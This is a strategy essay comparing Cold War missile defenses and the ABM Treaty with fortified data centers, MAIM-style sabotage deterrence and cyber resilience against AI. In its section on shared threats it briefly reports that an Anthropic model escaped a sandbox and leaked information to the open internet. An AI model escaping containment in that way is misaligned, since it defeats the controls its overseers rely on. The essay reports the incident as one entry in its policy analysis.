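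Gorbachev replied that he could not take seriously Reagan's offer to share the technology. According to the American notes of the meeting, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he pointed out that the United States would not even give the Soviets oil drilling equipment or milk factories. Sharing its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution", he said, and it would not happen. Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev said he doubted Reagan knew what the project contained.

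Reagan may well have meant his promise to share missile defenses with the Soviets, but the technology did not exist, and the Soviets would have been giving up their missiles in reliance on that promise. Later presidents would have had to hand the technology over, probably against the advice of their generals, since an enemy who has studied a defense can look for ways through it.

The next day the two leaders came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Both accepted a ten-year commitment to stay in the ABM Treaty, but they disagreed about what research it allowed. Gorbachev wanted to confine tests of space-based defenses to laboratories, while Reagan insisted on all the testing he believed the treaty permitted. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1986), a copy of the American record, Reagan asked why anybody would object to a defense against missiles that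 no longer existed. Gorbachev answered that the United States would be developing a system able to destroy Soviet nuclear forces while those forces were shrinking.

Gorbachev's worry makes sense even for an imperfect shield, because such a shield matters more when it faces fewer warheads. Reagan's proposal addressed this by delaying deployment until the ballistic missiles were gone, but Gorbachev would still have had to trust the United States not to deploy early.

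Both governments passed up a major agreement over a defense that neither expected to exist for years, partly because of domestic politics. Gorbachev said that people at home would call him a dummy if he let the tests go ahead, and Reagan said that giving in would badly hurt him in his own country. Gorbachev had also told Reagan the day before that SDI was not a military concern and that the Soviet response would be "asymmetrical". Jack Matlock, one of Reagan's advisers, later argued that confining tests to laboratories would have done SDI little harm because the research was still at an early stage.

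### Leaving the ABM Treaty

In December 2001 President Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which he said prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002, and the next day Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never entered into force. But a month earlier, Bush and Putin had signed another treaty to cut deployed strategic warheads, and Russia kept reducing its own.

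No race in warhead numbers followed the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, which is the best evidence for those who thought the treaty was unnecessary. But Russia's weak economy and aging Soviet missiles helped keep the numbers down, so its government may have wanted a larger force than it could afford. Russia also had little immediate reason to worry about American defenses. By 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, while the New START treaty allowed Russia to deploy 1,550 strategic warheads. Even if every interceptor had destroyed one warhead, about 97% of a full Russian attack would have got through.

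The Russians instead worked on getting past future defenses. In March 2018 Putin unveiled several new weapons and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal. One was Avangard, a glider that separates from its rocket and flies toward its target along a path that is hard to predict. It grew out of Albatros, a project Soviet engineers proposed in 1987 to defeat SDI. Podvig records that the Soviets flew the glider twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in February 2004, this time calling it an answer to the new American defenses. The withdrawal gave Russia a reason to continue the project, but Soviet engineers had invented the glider while the treaty was in force.

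Russia would probably have developed another of the weapons, the heavy Sarmat missile, even without American missile defenses, because it needed to replace old Soviet missiles built in Ukraine. Missile defense better explains Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone. Both are slower and more complicated than ordinary ballistic missiles, and their main military advantage is that they can go around or under American interceptors. Putin may also have wanted them for prestige, but it's hard to see why Russia would have spent so much on them if it hadn't expected to face missile defenses.

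### How much of China's build-up does missile defense explain?

China had a much smaller arsenal than Russia, so even a few interceptors could matter to it. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024. Suppose an American first strike destroyed 90% of them, and the United States then fired its 44 interceptors in pairs at the surviving warheads. If every pair worked, they would stop 22 warheads. That would be enough to stop all 20 left from a force of 200, but 38 of the 60 left from a force of 600 would get through.

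That is a generous estimate of what the interceptors could do, and not every Chinese warhead can reach the United States. It also depends heavily on how many warheads survive the first strike. If half of the original 200 survived, at least 78 would get past the interceptors without any build-up. Chinese planners therefore had more reason to worry about interceptors if they also feared that American weapons could find and destroy their missiles on the ground.

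The timing suggests that missile defense was not the main cause of China's nuclear buildup. China's arsenal grew slowly for most of the two decades after 2002, and its rapid expansion became obvious only in 2021, when satellite images revealed about 300 new missile silos. The United States had not added to its 44 interceptors since 2017. By 2021, relations between the two countries had become much worse, China was richer, and Chinese leaders had to think about a possible war over Taiwan. They may also have wanted a force that matched China's standing as a great power. China has published too little about its decisions for anyone to say how much each factor mattered.

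Missile defense is a better explanation for China's 2021 test of a glide vehicle than for its hundreds of missile silos. The glide vehicle traveled around the world before approaching its target. Such a weapon could reach the United States from the south, avoiding defenses designed mainly for missiles coming over the Arctic. The silos make China's missiles harder to destroy on the ground, but they do not help a warhead get past an interceptor.

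Before the build-up was visible, Milne (2017) interviewed American and Chinese experts and former officials for *Hope Springs Eternal*. Both sides generally believed that each country could do terrible harm to the other, but were unsure whether this would last. Milne's calculations suggested that the United States might still be able to reduce its losses under certain conditions. In those circumstances, a defense that is weak today can contribute to a build-up because planners worry about what it might become.

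Supporters of missile defense draw a different lesson. For more than twenty years after 2002, the United States said that its homeland interceptors were for threats like North Korea and that it would rely on deterrence against Russia and China. China roughly tripled its arsenal anyway. This is strong evidence against the view that American restraint would have been enough to prevent the build-up. It is weaker evidence that defenses did not matter, because the United States kept its system small by choice, and after 2002 no treaty stopped it from adding more.

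### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump dropped that distinction between North Korea and the great powers. He ordered plans for a defense against missiles "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which plainly included Russia and China. In May he unveiled Golden Dome, whose orbiting interceptors would attack missiles soon after launch. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* reports that he put the cost at $175 billion.

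Cost estimates have since diverged widely. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, the program's head, expected to spend $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that did everything in Trump's order. That averages $60 billion a year, compared with Guetlein's $18.5 billion. Guetlein said that outside analysts did not understand his design, but the Pentagon had refused to brief the budget office on it.

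In September 2026 Guetlein described a much more modest first stage. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems to protect against an attack by a smaller hostile state or a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage would add lasers and other new technology by 2035. Protecting leaders fits Wohlstetter's advice better than protecting cities does, because a country can retaliate only if somebody survives to give the order. But Russian and Chinese planners have to design missiles that will still be in service in 2035, so they have to consider the second stage as well as the first.

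Interceptors in orbit may also fail Nitze's cost condition. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any moment most are out of range of a given launch site. Suppose one in a hundred is in range. If a rival adds ten missiles and launches them all at once from the same area, the United States would need a thousand more interceptors. Cheaper rockets and satellites have made such a defense more practical than it was in the 1980s, but the rival still has the easier task.

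At the end of 2026, Golden Dome was still at an early stage and short of reliable funding. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests for the space-based interceptors, and flight tests were due to begin in 2027. The administration had asked Congress to fund much of the next year's work through a special budget bill, which could pass without the other party's votes but looked unlikely to. In August, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* reported the program head's warning that the effort would probably end without the extra money. On 19 November, Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reported that a Republican-led Senate committee wanted to cut the request sharply and thought that relying on the special bill threatened the program. That week, deputy director Marcia Holmes said work was continuing with money the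 Pentagon had already committed, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

### What have Russia and China said about it?

Russia and China criticized Golden Dome in a joint statement on 8 May 2025, before Trump had presented the details. A year later, after a summit in Beijing, Xi and Putin called it "a clear threat to strategic stability", as Wang reported in *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*.

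Some officials also treat missile defense as a sign of hostile plans. At the United Nations on 21 October 2026, the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov called Golden Dome evidence that American activity in space was aggressive. He said its purpose was to let the United States use or threaten force in space and from space, according to RIA Novosti's *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД* (2026). Orbital interceptors are more open to this charge than shelters are, because a device that can destroy a missile in flight may also be able to destroy a satellite.

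A month earlier, the United States had made such suspicions easier to believe by acknowledging that it operated weapons in orbit, according to CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026). China's foreign ministry responded by calling on the United States to stop preparing for war in space, according to Xinhua's *Китай призывает США прекратить наращивание вооружений и подготовку к военным действиям* (2026). In Sputnik's report on the same UN debate, *中國裁軍大使呼籲防止外空軍備競賽和武器化* (2026), China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called for a treaty banning weapons in space. Neither Chinese official mentioned Golden Dome in the reported remarks, so they may have been objecting to American space weapons in general.

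These statements are obviously useful as propaganda. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China-Russia Fact Sheet* notes that both countries condemned Golden Dome while developing their own anti-satellite and advanced strike weapons. Russia also has interceptors around Moscow. Neither government is known to have started developing a major weapon because of Golden Dome, and the Russian gliders and Chinese silos predate Trump's order.

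Russia's actions also suggest less immediate alarm than its words. In September 2025, four months after Trump unveiled the system, Putin offered to keep observing the limits in New START for a year after the treaty expired. A government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate soon would be unlikely to offer to cap its missiles. But Putin also warned that the offer could be undone by American interceptors in space, which belong to the later stages of the program.

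Trump did not take up the proposal, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026. According to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026), some American politicians had argued that extending the limits would make it harder to respond to China's build-up. Russia and the United States can now add warheads without breaking any agreement, while Golden Dome's second stage is still years away from being able to stop one.

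## Which AI defenses resemble a missile shield?

Strategists have compared fortified data centers with missile shields more directly than any other AI defense. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) drew the comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the training-data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that if only one country had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, it might be able to dominate every other country, so its rivals would see this coming and try to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

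Under MAIM, countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, so none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe steps with time to negotiate between them. A rival might begin with spying and covert interference, then turn to open disruption, and then consider physical attacks on AI facilities. The last step would be to threaten assets unrelated to AI.

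Under MAIM, most AI development is not supposed to provoke an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name "intelligence recursion", a stage at which AI systems design their successors without people, as an activity worth deterring. They write that most projections suggest it would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

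### The case for leaving data centers exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues want understandings against fortifying data centers, and they treat the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers exposed to each other's missiles, as a precedent. They warn that even rumors of hardening could alarm a rival. Hendrycks also told Lawfare, a national security website, that an effective missile shield would be totally destabilizing.

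Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a country would be free to seek dominance if its AI project were too well fortified for anyone to disable. They also doubt that such fortification is practical, because burying data centers would be very expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily. A company that tried to protect everything would spend time and money on protection while its competitors spent theirs on AI.

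The limits that Hendrycks and colleagues propose apply to AI projects rather than populations, so a country could accept all of them and still patch its hospitals' software, stockpile vaccines and practice running its waterworks by hand.

Computer security at AI companies is harder to classify. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney shows that the advice depends on the goal. People who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want data centers in remote places. They should also want AI companies to keep their security below level 5, the top of the scale, so that rivals can watch American projects and disrupt them with hacking instead of missiles. People who prefer the race should want hardened data centers and training spread over many sites.

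If a rival government can break in to disrupt a model, it can probably also steal the model and use it to attack the public. Yet theft could make sabotage less likely. Delaney points out that if China could keep stealing American models, the United States might never gain a large lead, and China would have no need to attack. Stronger security for model weights protects the public but also takes away a rival's least violent way of keeping up, so it is more likely than vaccines to alarm that rival.

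### City or silo?

Many Cold War strategists opposed defending cities but, like McNamara, accepted defending missile silos. Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centers like cities when they oppose fortifying the centers, but like silos when they recommend building them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The answer depends partly on what a data center is doing.

| Target | Why an enemy would attack it | What its owner could do if nobody could attack it |
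|---|---|---|
| City | To punish its owner | Start a war with less to fear |
| Missile silo | To prevent retaliation | Wait out a crisis and still be able to retaliate |
| Data center running everyday services | To disrupt the economy or the military | Keep those services running |
| Data center training a far more powerful AI | To stop its owner from gaining a decisive strategic advantage | Finish the AI and perhaps gain that advantage |

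The comparison with silos works well if the main danger is that an exposed data center tempts a rival to attack. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), RAND political scientist Karl Mueller advised governments to reduce weaknesses that might invite a preventive attack by a rival worried about their progress. He also noted that most ways of protecting AI facilities provide little offensive power compared with the tools of conventional war.

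But how much a protected silo reassures rivals depends on the missile inside it. A missile that is useful only for retaliation does not threaten a country that has no plans to attack, whereas a protected training run might produce something that its owner could use to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotaging AI projects to American action against Iran's nuclear program, which suggests that a data center is more like a weapons plant than a city or a silo. A government that buries a uranium enrichment plant is protecting its chance of getting a weapon, not its people or an existing deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja also list advanced ABM technology among the "superweapons" that superintelligent AI might develop. If they are right, a fortified data center could be where a country invents a working missile shield.

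How much a rival should worry therefore depends on what AI can do. In the same RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI will not let a country escape nuclear retaliation, so a large lead in AI would give it limited leverage over another nuclear power. If he is right, a hardened data center is no more threatening than a hardened aircraft factory. However, Mueller stresses that leaders will act on their beliefs about AI, which may be wrong.

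A defense that would make a rivalry more stable once finished can still be dangerous while it is being built. If sabotage would probably work this year but not after a data center's bunker is finished, a worried government has a reason to attack now. In a comment on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney), a defender of MAIM suggested that a country could threaten any project that tried to build a large underground data center. Fortifying early would reduce this danger, because few leaders would risk a war over an AI system that might not exist for years.

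Who builds the defenses also matters. If the country that is ahead in AI fortifies its data centers, its rivals lose a way to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. A country that is behind mostly protects itself from being pushed further behind. While the United States leads, fortified Chinese data centers should therefore worry Washington less than fortified American ones worry Beijing, though American officials might not see it that way.

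### Does MAIM turn nuclear deterrence upside down?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of RAND argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He believes nuclear peace rested on forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, which made a first strike pointless. MAIM would have each country keep a preventive attack ready and leave its own AI projects vulnerable to one. Mazarr instead recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities as part of a broader resilience program.

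Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered similar objections in September 2025. They wrote that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, because MAIM works by preemption. A country would disable an AI project when it saw an imminent threat, so it would not need weapons that could survive a first strike. The threat of sabotage could deter even if nobody could prove who was responsible.

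That reply is fair, but it weakens the ABM precedent. Supporters of the ABM Treaty wanted to preserve each country's ability to retaliate, while an agreement against fortifying data centers would preserve the ability to attack first. The treaty also let each country defend a field of missile silos, so its negotiators did not think everything had to stay exposed.

Hendrycks and colleagues can still make a broader comparison. A country with a perfect missile shield could ignore its rivals' threats, and so could a country with superintelligence and an AI project safe from attack. This version does not depend on retaliation, but it assumes that AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which Fearon disputes.

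RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have since developed the opposing view in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. In nuclear planning, "riding out" an attack meant absorbing it before deciding how to respond. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's rapidly improving AI weapons. They do not present this as a way to win the AI race or slow it down.

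Others see hardening as a way to keep the option of winning. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States hardens its AI projects, conceals their progress and commits itself to massive retaliation against sabotage. They call this risky, but say that it "retains the option of decisive US victory". A Chinese planner who saw a new American bunker could not easily tell whether it was built for Frelinger and Mueller's reasons or to keep that option open.

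### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Exposed data centers can keep the peace only if the threat to them changes what governments do. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), an essay for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that it would. As Mazarr summarizes their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither could count on good enough intelligence about the other's progress, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could also prevent the attack.

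The essay warns that governments would watch each other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity, producing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates the danger of attacking on poor intelligence, with or without MAIM. They think inspections and continued talks could reduce that danger. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

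The two sides may also be counting different targets. The American AI industry has hundreds of sites if one includes power plants, chip factories and ordinary data centers, but far fewer that can train the most advanced models. An attacker could delay one project without hitting every site, but would have to do much more to keep the country from starting again elsewhere.

The RAND essay raises a different objection that is harder to answer. If a government gives in to the threat and halts its AI project, it loses the project. If it carries on and a rival wrecks the project, it is little worse off, so it might as well try. David Abecassis makes a similar point in *Refining MAIM*, a critique for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A threat to a city is different, because the government can keep the city safe by giving in.

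Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined country. Threats against particularly risky methods, such as intelligence recursion, might push the country toward safer ones. It would also have to divert resources from AI to protection. If it kept hardening its project while refusing negotiations and inspections, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" that it had belligerent intentions. But the country might be hardening its project only to protect it from those rivals' threats.

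Threats to retaliate in kind are weak for a related reason. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr observed that a country losing the AI race might gladly give up its own program to destroy its rival's, like a chess player trading a rook for a queen. The United States therefore cannot deter an attack on its data centers by threatening Chinese ones. It would have to threaten something China values more or make its own data centers harder to attack. This is a good argument for hardening, especially against covert sabotage, because the United States might not know whom to punish.

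Delaney's estimates suggest that MAIM is far from certain to work. He sees about a 70% chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If it does, he sees about a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as proposed.

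The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which could lead to a major war. These are one analyst's rough guesses, but they suggest that a failed attempt at MAIM is nearly as likely as a successful one. Hardening could shift this balance either way. China would be less likely to attack if it expected to fail, but the United States would be less likely to back down if an attack did little damage.

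### Where ordinary resilience comes in

Losing an AI project may not be enough to deter a determined government, so a rival could turn to the top of MAIM's escalation ladder and threaten a power grid, a port or something else the government values. A society that could keep running through such an attack would have less to fear from the threat, so societal defenses against AI could indirectly resemble a missile shield.

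Suppose, using invented figures, that dominance is worth 100 to a country and halting its AI project is worth zero. If sabotage has an 80% chance of working, racing has an expected value of 20. To make racing a bad choice, a rival must then threaten other harm greater than 20. If hardened data centers cut the chance of successful sabotage to 50%, the rival must threaten more than 50. The table shows the value of racing when the rival can do other harm of 30, and when societal resilience halves that harm.

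| Data centers | Ordinary society | Resilient society |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | −10 | +5 |
| Hardened | +20 | +35 |

When a country's data centers are exposed to sabotage, resilience is enough to make racing worthwhile. That result depends on the numbers chosen, but both kinds of protection always make racing more attractive. The harder it is to sabotage a country's data centers, the more its rivals must rely on threats against the rest of society. Bunkers for AI companies could therefore make rivals more suspicious of protection for hospitals and power plants.

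The effect is probably small. A nuclear power can threaten far worse harm than a blackout, and software patches don't stop missiles. Threats against civilian infrastructure are also dangerous to carry out. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If Chinese leaders already hesitate to cause a blackout for fear of nuclear war, a more resilient grid reduces their leverage only slightly.

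Resilience also affects MAIM only if a country is seeking dominance. Otherwise, it protects the country from criminals, terrorists and accidents without depriving rivals of a threat they need. Mueller concludes that many resilience measures "pose little or no threat to others", although they can be expensive. He is more cautious about protecting AI projects, because a government cannot both make itself as safe as possible from attack and reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable.

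### Are governments and companies hardening data centers?

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centers. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then published a list of targets that included dozens of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and other American companies.

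The strikes did moderate damage but disrupted services from banking to shopping, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. On 11 March, a strike on a data center linked to an Iranian bank disrupted pay for Iran's own forces.

These attacks were unrelated to stopping a bid for superintelligence, and they gave every data center owner an ordinary reason to protect their facilities. Protection is therefore weaker evidence of a plan to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja made their claim about belligerent intentions before the attacks, and it is now convincing only if a country also refuses inspections or protects its AI training sites much more heavily than other data centers.

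Most of the known protection for data centers is modest. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports a surge in inquiries about security services and says some sites use robot dogs. Britain was considering cybersecurity rules for data centers, and experts told a congressional subcommittee that Washington needed to do more. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) also found that protection lagged behind AI's growing strategic importance. Guards and better passwords help against thieves and saboteurs but would not stop a missile, so a rival would keep its most destructive options.

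There are some signs of stronger protection. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that the American military was looking for ways to protect AI systems it takes into combat zones. *Hardened compute* (Miller, 2026) describes governments and companies investing in fortified underground data centers. But there is little public evidence that American or Chinese companies have buried the huge sites where they train their most advanced models. Cost is one likely reason, since Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* notes that hardened facilities are more expensive.

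Companies are also building larger data centers. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* predicts that new "megacampuses" will become high-value targets and that the spread of data centers to new regions could change how armies plan for war. Having a few very large campuses suits MAIM because a rival can see them and would have fewer places to attack. But companies build them for commercial reasons and might spread their work over more sites if that became cheaper.

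Governments have limited control over how well the AI industry is protected. Mueller points out that American companies may refuse to sacrifice efficiency for protection they do not think they need. He also thinks it would be difficult to leave the American AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China, because it is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies. An American president who promised to keep data centers exposed would have to persuade or force those companies to comply, including any that wanted better protection after the attacks in the Gulf.

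## Where does the comparison with nuclear defenses break down?

Cold War governments built missile shields and fallout shelters against a nuclear attack that never came. Societal defenses against AI must counter many kinds of attackers, some of whom are already active. Most of the differences make AI defenses less provocative than nuclear ones. The main exception is the speed of AI progress, which makes it harder for a rival to know what it faces.

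### No agreed balance to upset

The parties to the ABM Treaty agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles, so building a nationwide shield would have violated the treaty. The United States and China have no such agreement about AI or hacking, and each denounces the other for breaking into its infrastructure. In August 2026 American authorities seized internet domains that they said Chinese state hackers had used against critical infrastructure. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry replied by accusing the United States of attacking China's National Time Service Center and preparing for destructive attacks later. A government that condemns hacking this way can't easily object when the other side improves its security.

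A rival can value its opponent's vulnerability even if nobody has agreed to preserve it. McNamara worried about how Soviet leaders would react to Nike-X more than five years before the ABM Treaty. The lack of an agreement matters less than the fact that nuclear retaliation remains in place whatever happens to AI. As an invented example, suppose Chinese nuclear weapons could do 1,000 units of harm to the United States and Chinese hackers could do 30. A perfect cyber defense would cut the harm from an all-out war by only 3%, while a missile shield that stopped half the warheads would cut it by almost half. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, expects advanced AI to speed up and distort nuclear deterrence more than replace it.

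Hacking is also a poor basis for a lasting balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) examines 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jervis helped collect, including that cyber capabilities are short-lived and their effects are hard to predict. A missile submarine can serve for decades, but a hidden way into a power company's network may disappear when the company replaces its computers. Chinese planners who rely on such access must expect to lose some of it even if the United States takes no special steps to protect itself.

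For these reasons, AI defenses should be less provocative than missile shields. The reassurance is weaker in a limited conflict, where leaders may think neither side will use nuclear weapons.

### Many small attacks instead of one vast one

If a country launches 1,000 warheads and a shield stops 90% of them, the 100 that get through can still ruin the victim. A defense that stops 90% of the 1,000 attempts criminals make to break into hospitals over a year prevents 900 break-ins, so it is worth having even if there is never a war.

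Cyberattacks are common. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites Google's count of 90 previously unknown software flaws that attackers exploited in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have found criminals and government-linked groups using AI tools in their operations. Chinese observers can therefore watch American hospitals and banks use their cyber defenses all the time, whereas Soviet observers never saw Americans shelter from a nuclear attack.

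The variety of attacks also limits how much any one defense can reduce a rival's ability to attack. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of breaches and by misusing passwords or other credentials in 22%. Perfect software would not have stopped the breaches that relied on credentials. Even if defenders fixed every software flaw a rival knew about, the rival could still try stolen passwords, bribed employees or tampered equipment.

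AI defenses are also less provocative than nuclear defenses because they have an obvious everyday use and leave a rival with alternatives. But a country that deals with small attacks every week will probably cope better with a large one, so a military planner wouldn't ignore its defenses altogether.

### Threats that both countries face

Some of the worst damage to computer systems involves no enemy. The Cipher Brief's *Deterrence Is Not Enough in the Age of Synthetic Asymmetry* reports that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused an estimated $10 billion in losses worldwide in 2024. Lohn's list of attackers includes criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and disgruntled employees as well as states. AI systems can also cause trouble that nobody intended. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* notes that Anthropic's model escaped from a sandbox, an environment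 meant to contain it, and leaked information to the open internet.

The Chinese government also wants protection. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on building a comprehensive security barrier for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that the article listed six risks, including political ones. A defense that most peaceful states would build anyway is weak evidence of hostile intent, so it should barely raise a rival's suspicion.

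Countries also had innocent reasons to build nuclear defenses, such as the risk of an accidental launch. With AI, the threats that provide an innocent reason are much more common and can justify much more of the defense. Crime is a good reason for a hospital to keep backups, but a less convincing one for preparing military bases to operate for months without outside networks, so a rival could still learn something from that part of a program.

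This could change as AI makes small groups more dangerous. If a few terrorists could black out a region, even a peaceful government would want a power grid that could survive a very large attack. Its rival would then have less reason to see a strong grid as preparation for war.

AI defenses look less like evidence of hostile intentions when rivals face the same threats. But a rival could still object that the defenses remove its means of retaliation, since a power grid built to survive terrorist attacks would also be harder for China to shut down.

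### Repairs that protect the rival too

Unlike an American missile interceptor, which could not protect Moscow, an American fix to widely used software can protect computers in Beijing. Much of the world's infrastructure runs on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. When the maintainers of Linux, an open-source operating system, fix a flaw, they publish the new code. The makers of different versions of Linux then include it in updates that users install.

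One example is Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in Linux since 2017 and let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration*, by the Chinese security company Antiy, describes the flaw's discovery as joint work by people and AI. *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)*, a notice from HKUST(GZ), a university in mainland China, warned that the flaw affected all major versions of Linux. The Chinese system deepin offered a fix on 30 April 2026, and its *Urgent Security Update* (2026) told users to upgrade immediately. Such updates are routine. On 30 August, openEuler, another Chinese version of Linux, released fixes for 27 flaws at once, listed in its *OESA-2026-3532* (2026).

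Repairs of this kind also deprive the defender of some of its own weapons. If an American spy agency had been saving a Linux flaw to use against China, it would lose that option once Chinese users installed the fix. A country that planned to attack through shared software would have a reason to keep flaws secret, so publishing repairs is some evidence that a country has other priorities.

The protection does not reach everyone at the same time. In a commentary translated by ChinaTalk, China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC acknowledged that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same open-source software. But they complained that Chinese companies could not join Project Glasswing, and so would have to find and fix the flaws themselves and stay exposed for longer. Some delays affect Americans too. In October, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8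 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported that two of the most popular versions of Linux still lacked fixes for a serious flaw that was already public.

Even a short delay can matter if people keep finding new flaws. Suppose American companies fix ten serious flaws a month, and each fix reaches China a month later. Every flaw is eventually fixed in both countries, but at any moment about ten are fixed in the United States and still open in China. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

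Repairs to shared software are clearly less provocative than an interceptor, as long as the rival gets them quickly. But some AI defenses don't protect the rival, such as a plan for running an American waterworks by hand, which does not protect people in China. Public-health measures help rivals more, because stopping an outbreak in one country makes it less likely to spread to others.

### Is attack still cheaper than defense?

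McNamara's staff could estimate how much the Soviet Union would have to spend to offset each dollar of American missile defense, but no comparable figure exists for cyberattacks. Lohn notes that estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million, and he found no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

Several assessments suggest that AI may help attackers more than defenders for now. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warned that new developments in AI might disproportionately help attackers, partly because the best models were becoming more expensive to run. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also expects attackers to gain in the near term, but says AI could eventually put defenders in a stronger position. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), Britain's cyber security agency also thinks AI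 could favor defenders in the long term, as long as they adopt it at least as quickly as attackers do.

Defenders are struggling because AI has cut the cost of finding flaws much more than the cost of fixing them. Pesoli and colleagues separate the cost of finding possible flaws from the costs of checking them, proving that they can cause harm, preparing repairs and releasing them. The table illustrates the problem with invented figures, which assume that labor costs $100 an hour and, for simplicity, omit the cost of proving harm.

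| Step | Cost for 1,000 possible flaws |
|---|---|
| Finding them with AI, at $20 each | $20,000 |
| Checking them, at two hours each | $200,000 |
| Repairing and releasing fixes for the 900 real ones, at 20 hours each | $1,800,000 |

Each repair costs about $2,200. If AI could find the flaws for free, the defender would save only 1%. An attacker benefits more from cheap searching because it may need only one good flaw and doesn't have to repair any. Turning that flaw into a working attack can still be very difficult. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5–7 million in 2024 for a working attack on iPhones through unknown flaws, and they warn that such attacks remain expensive even when bug reports are cheap.

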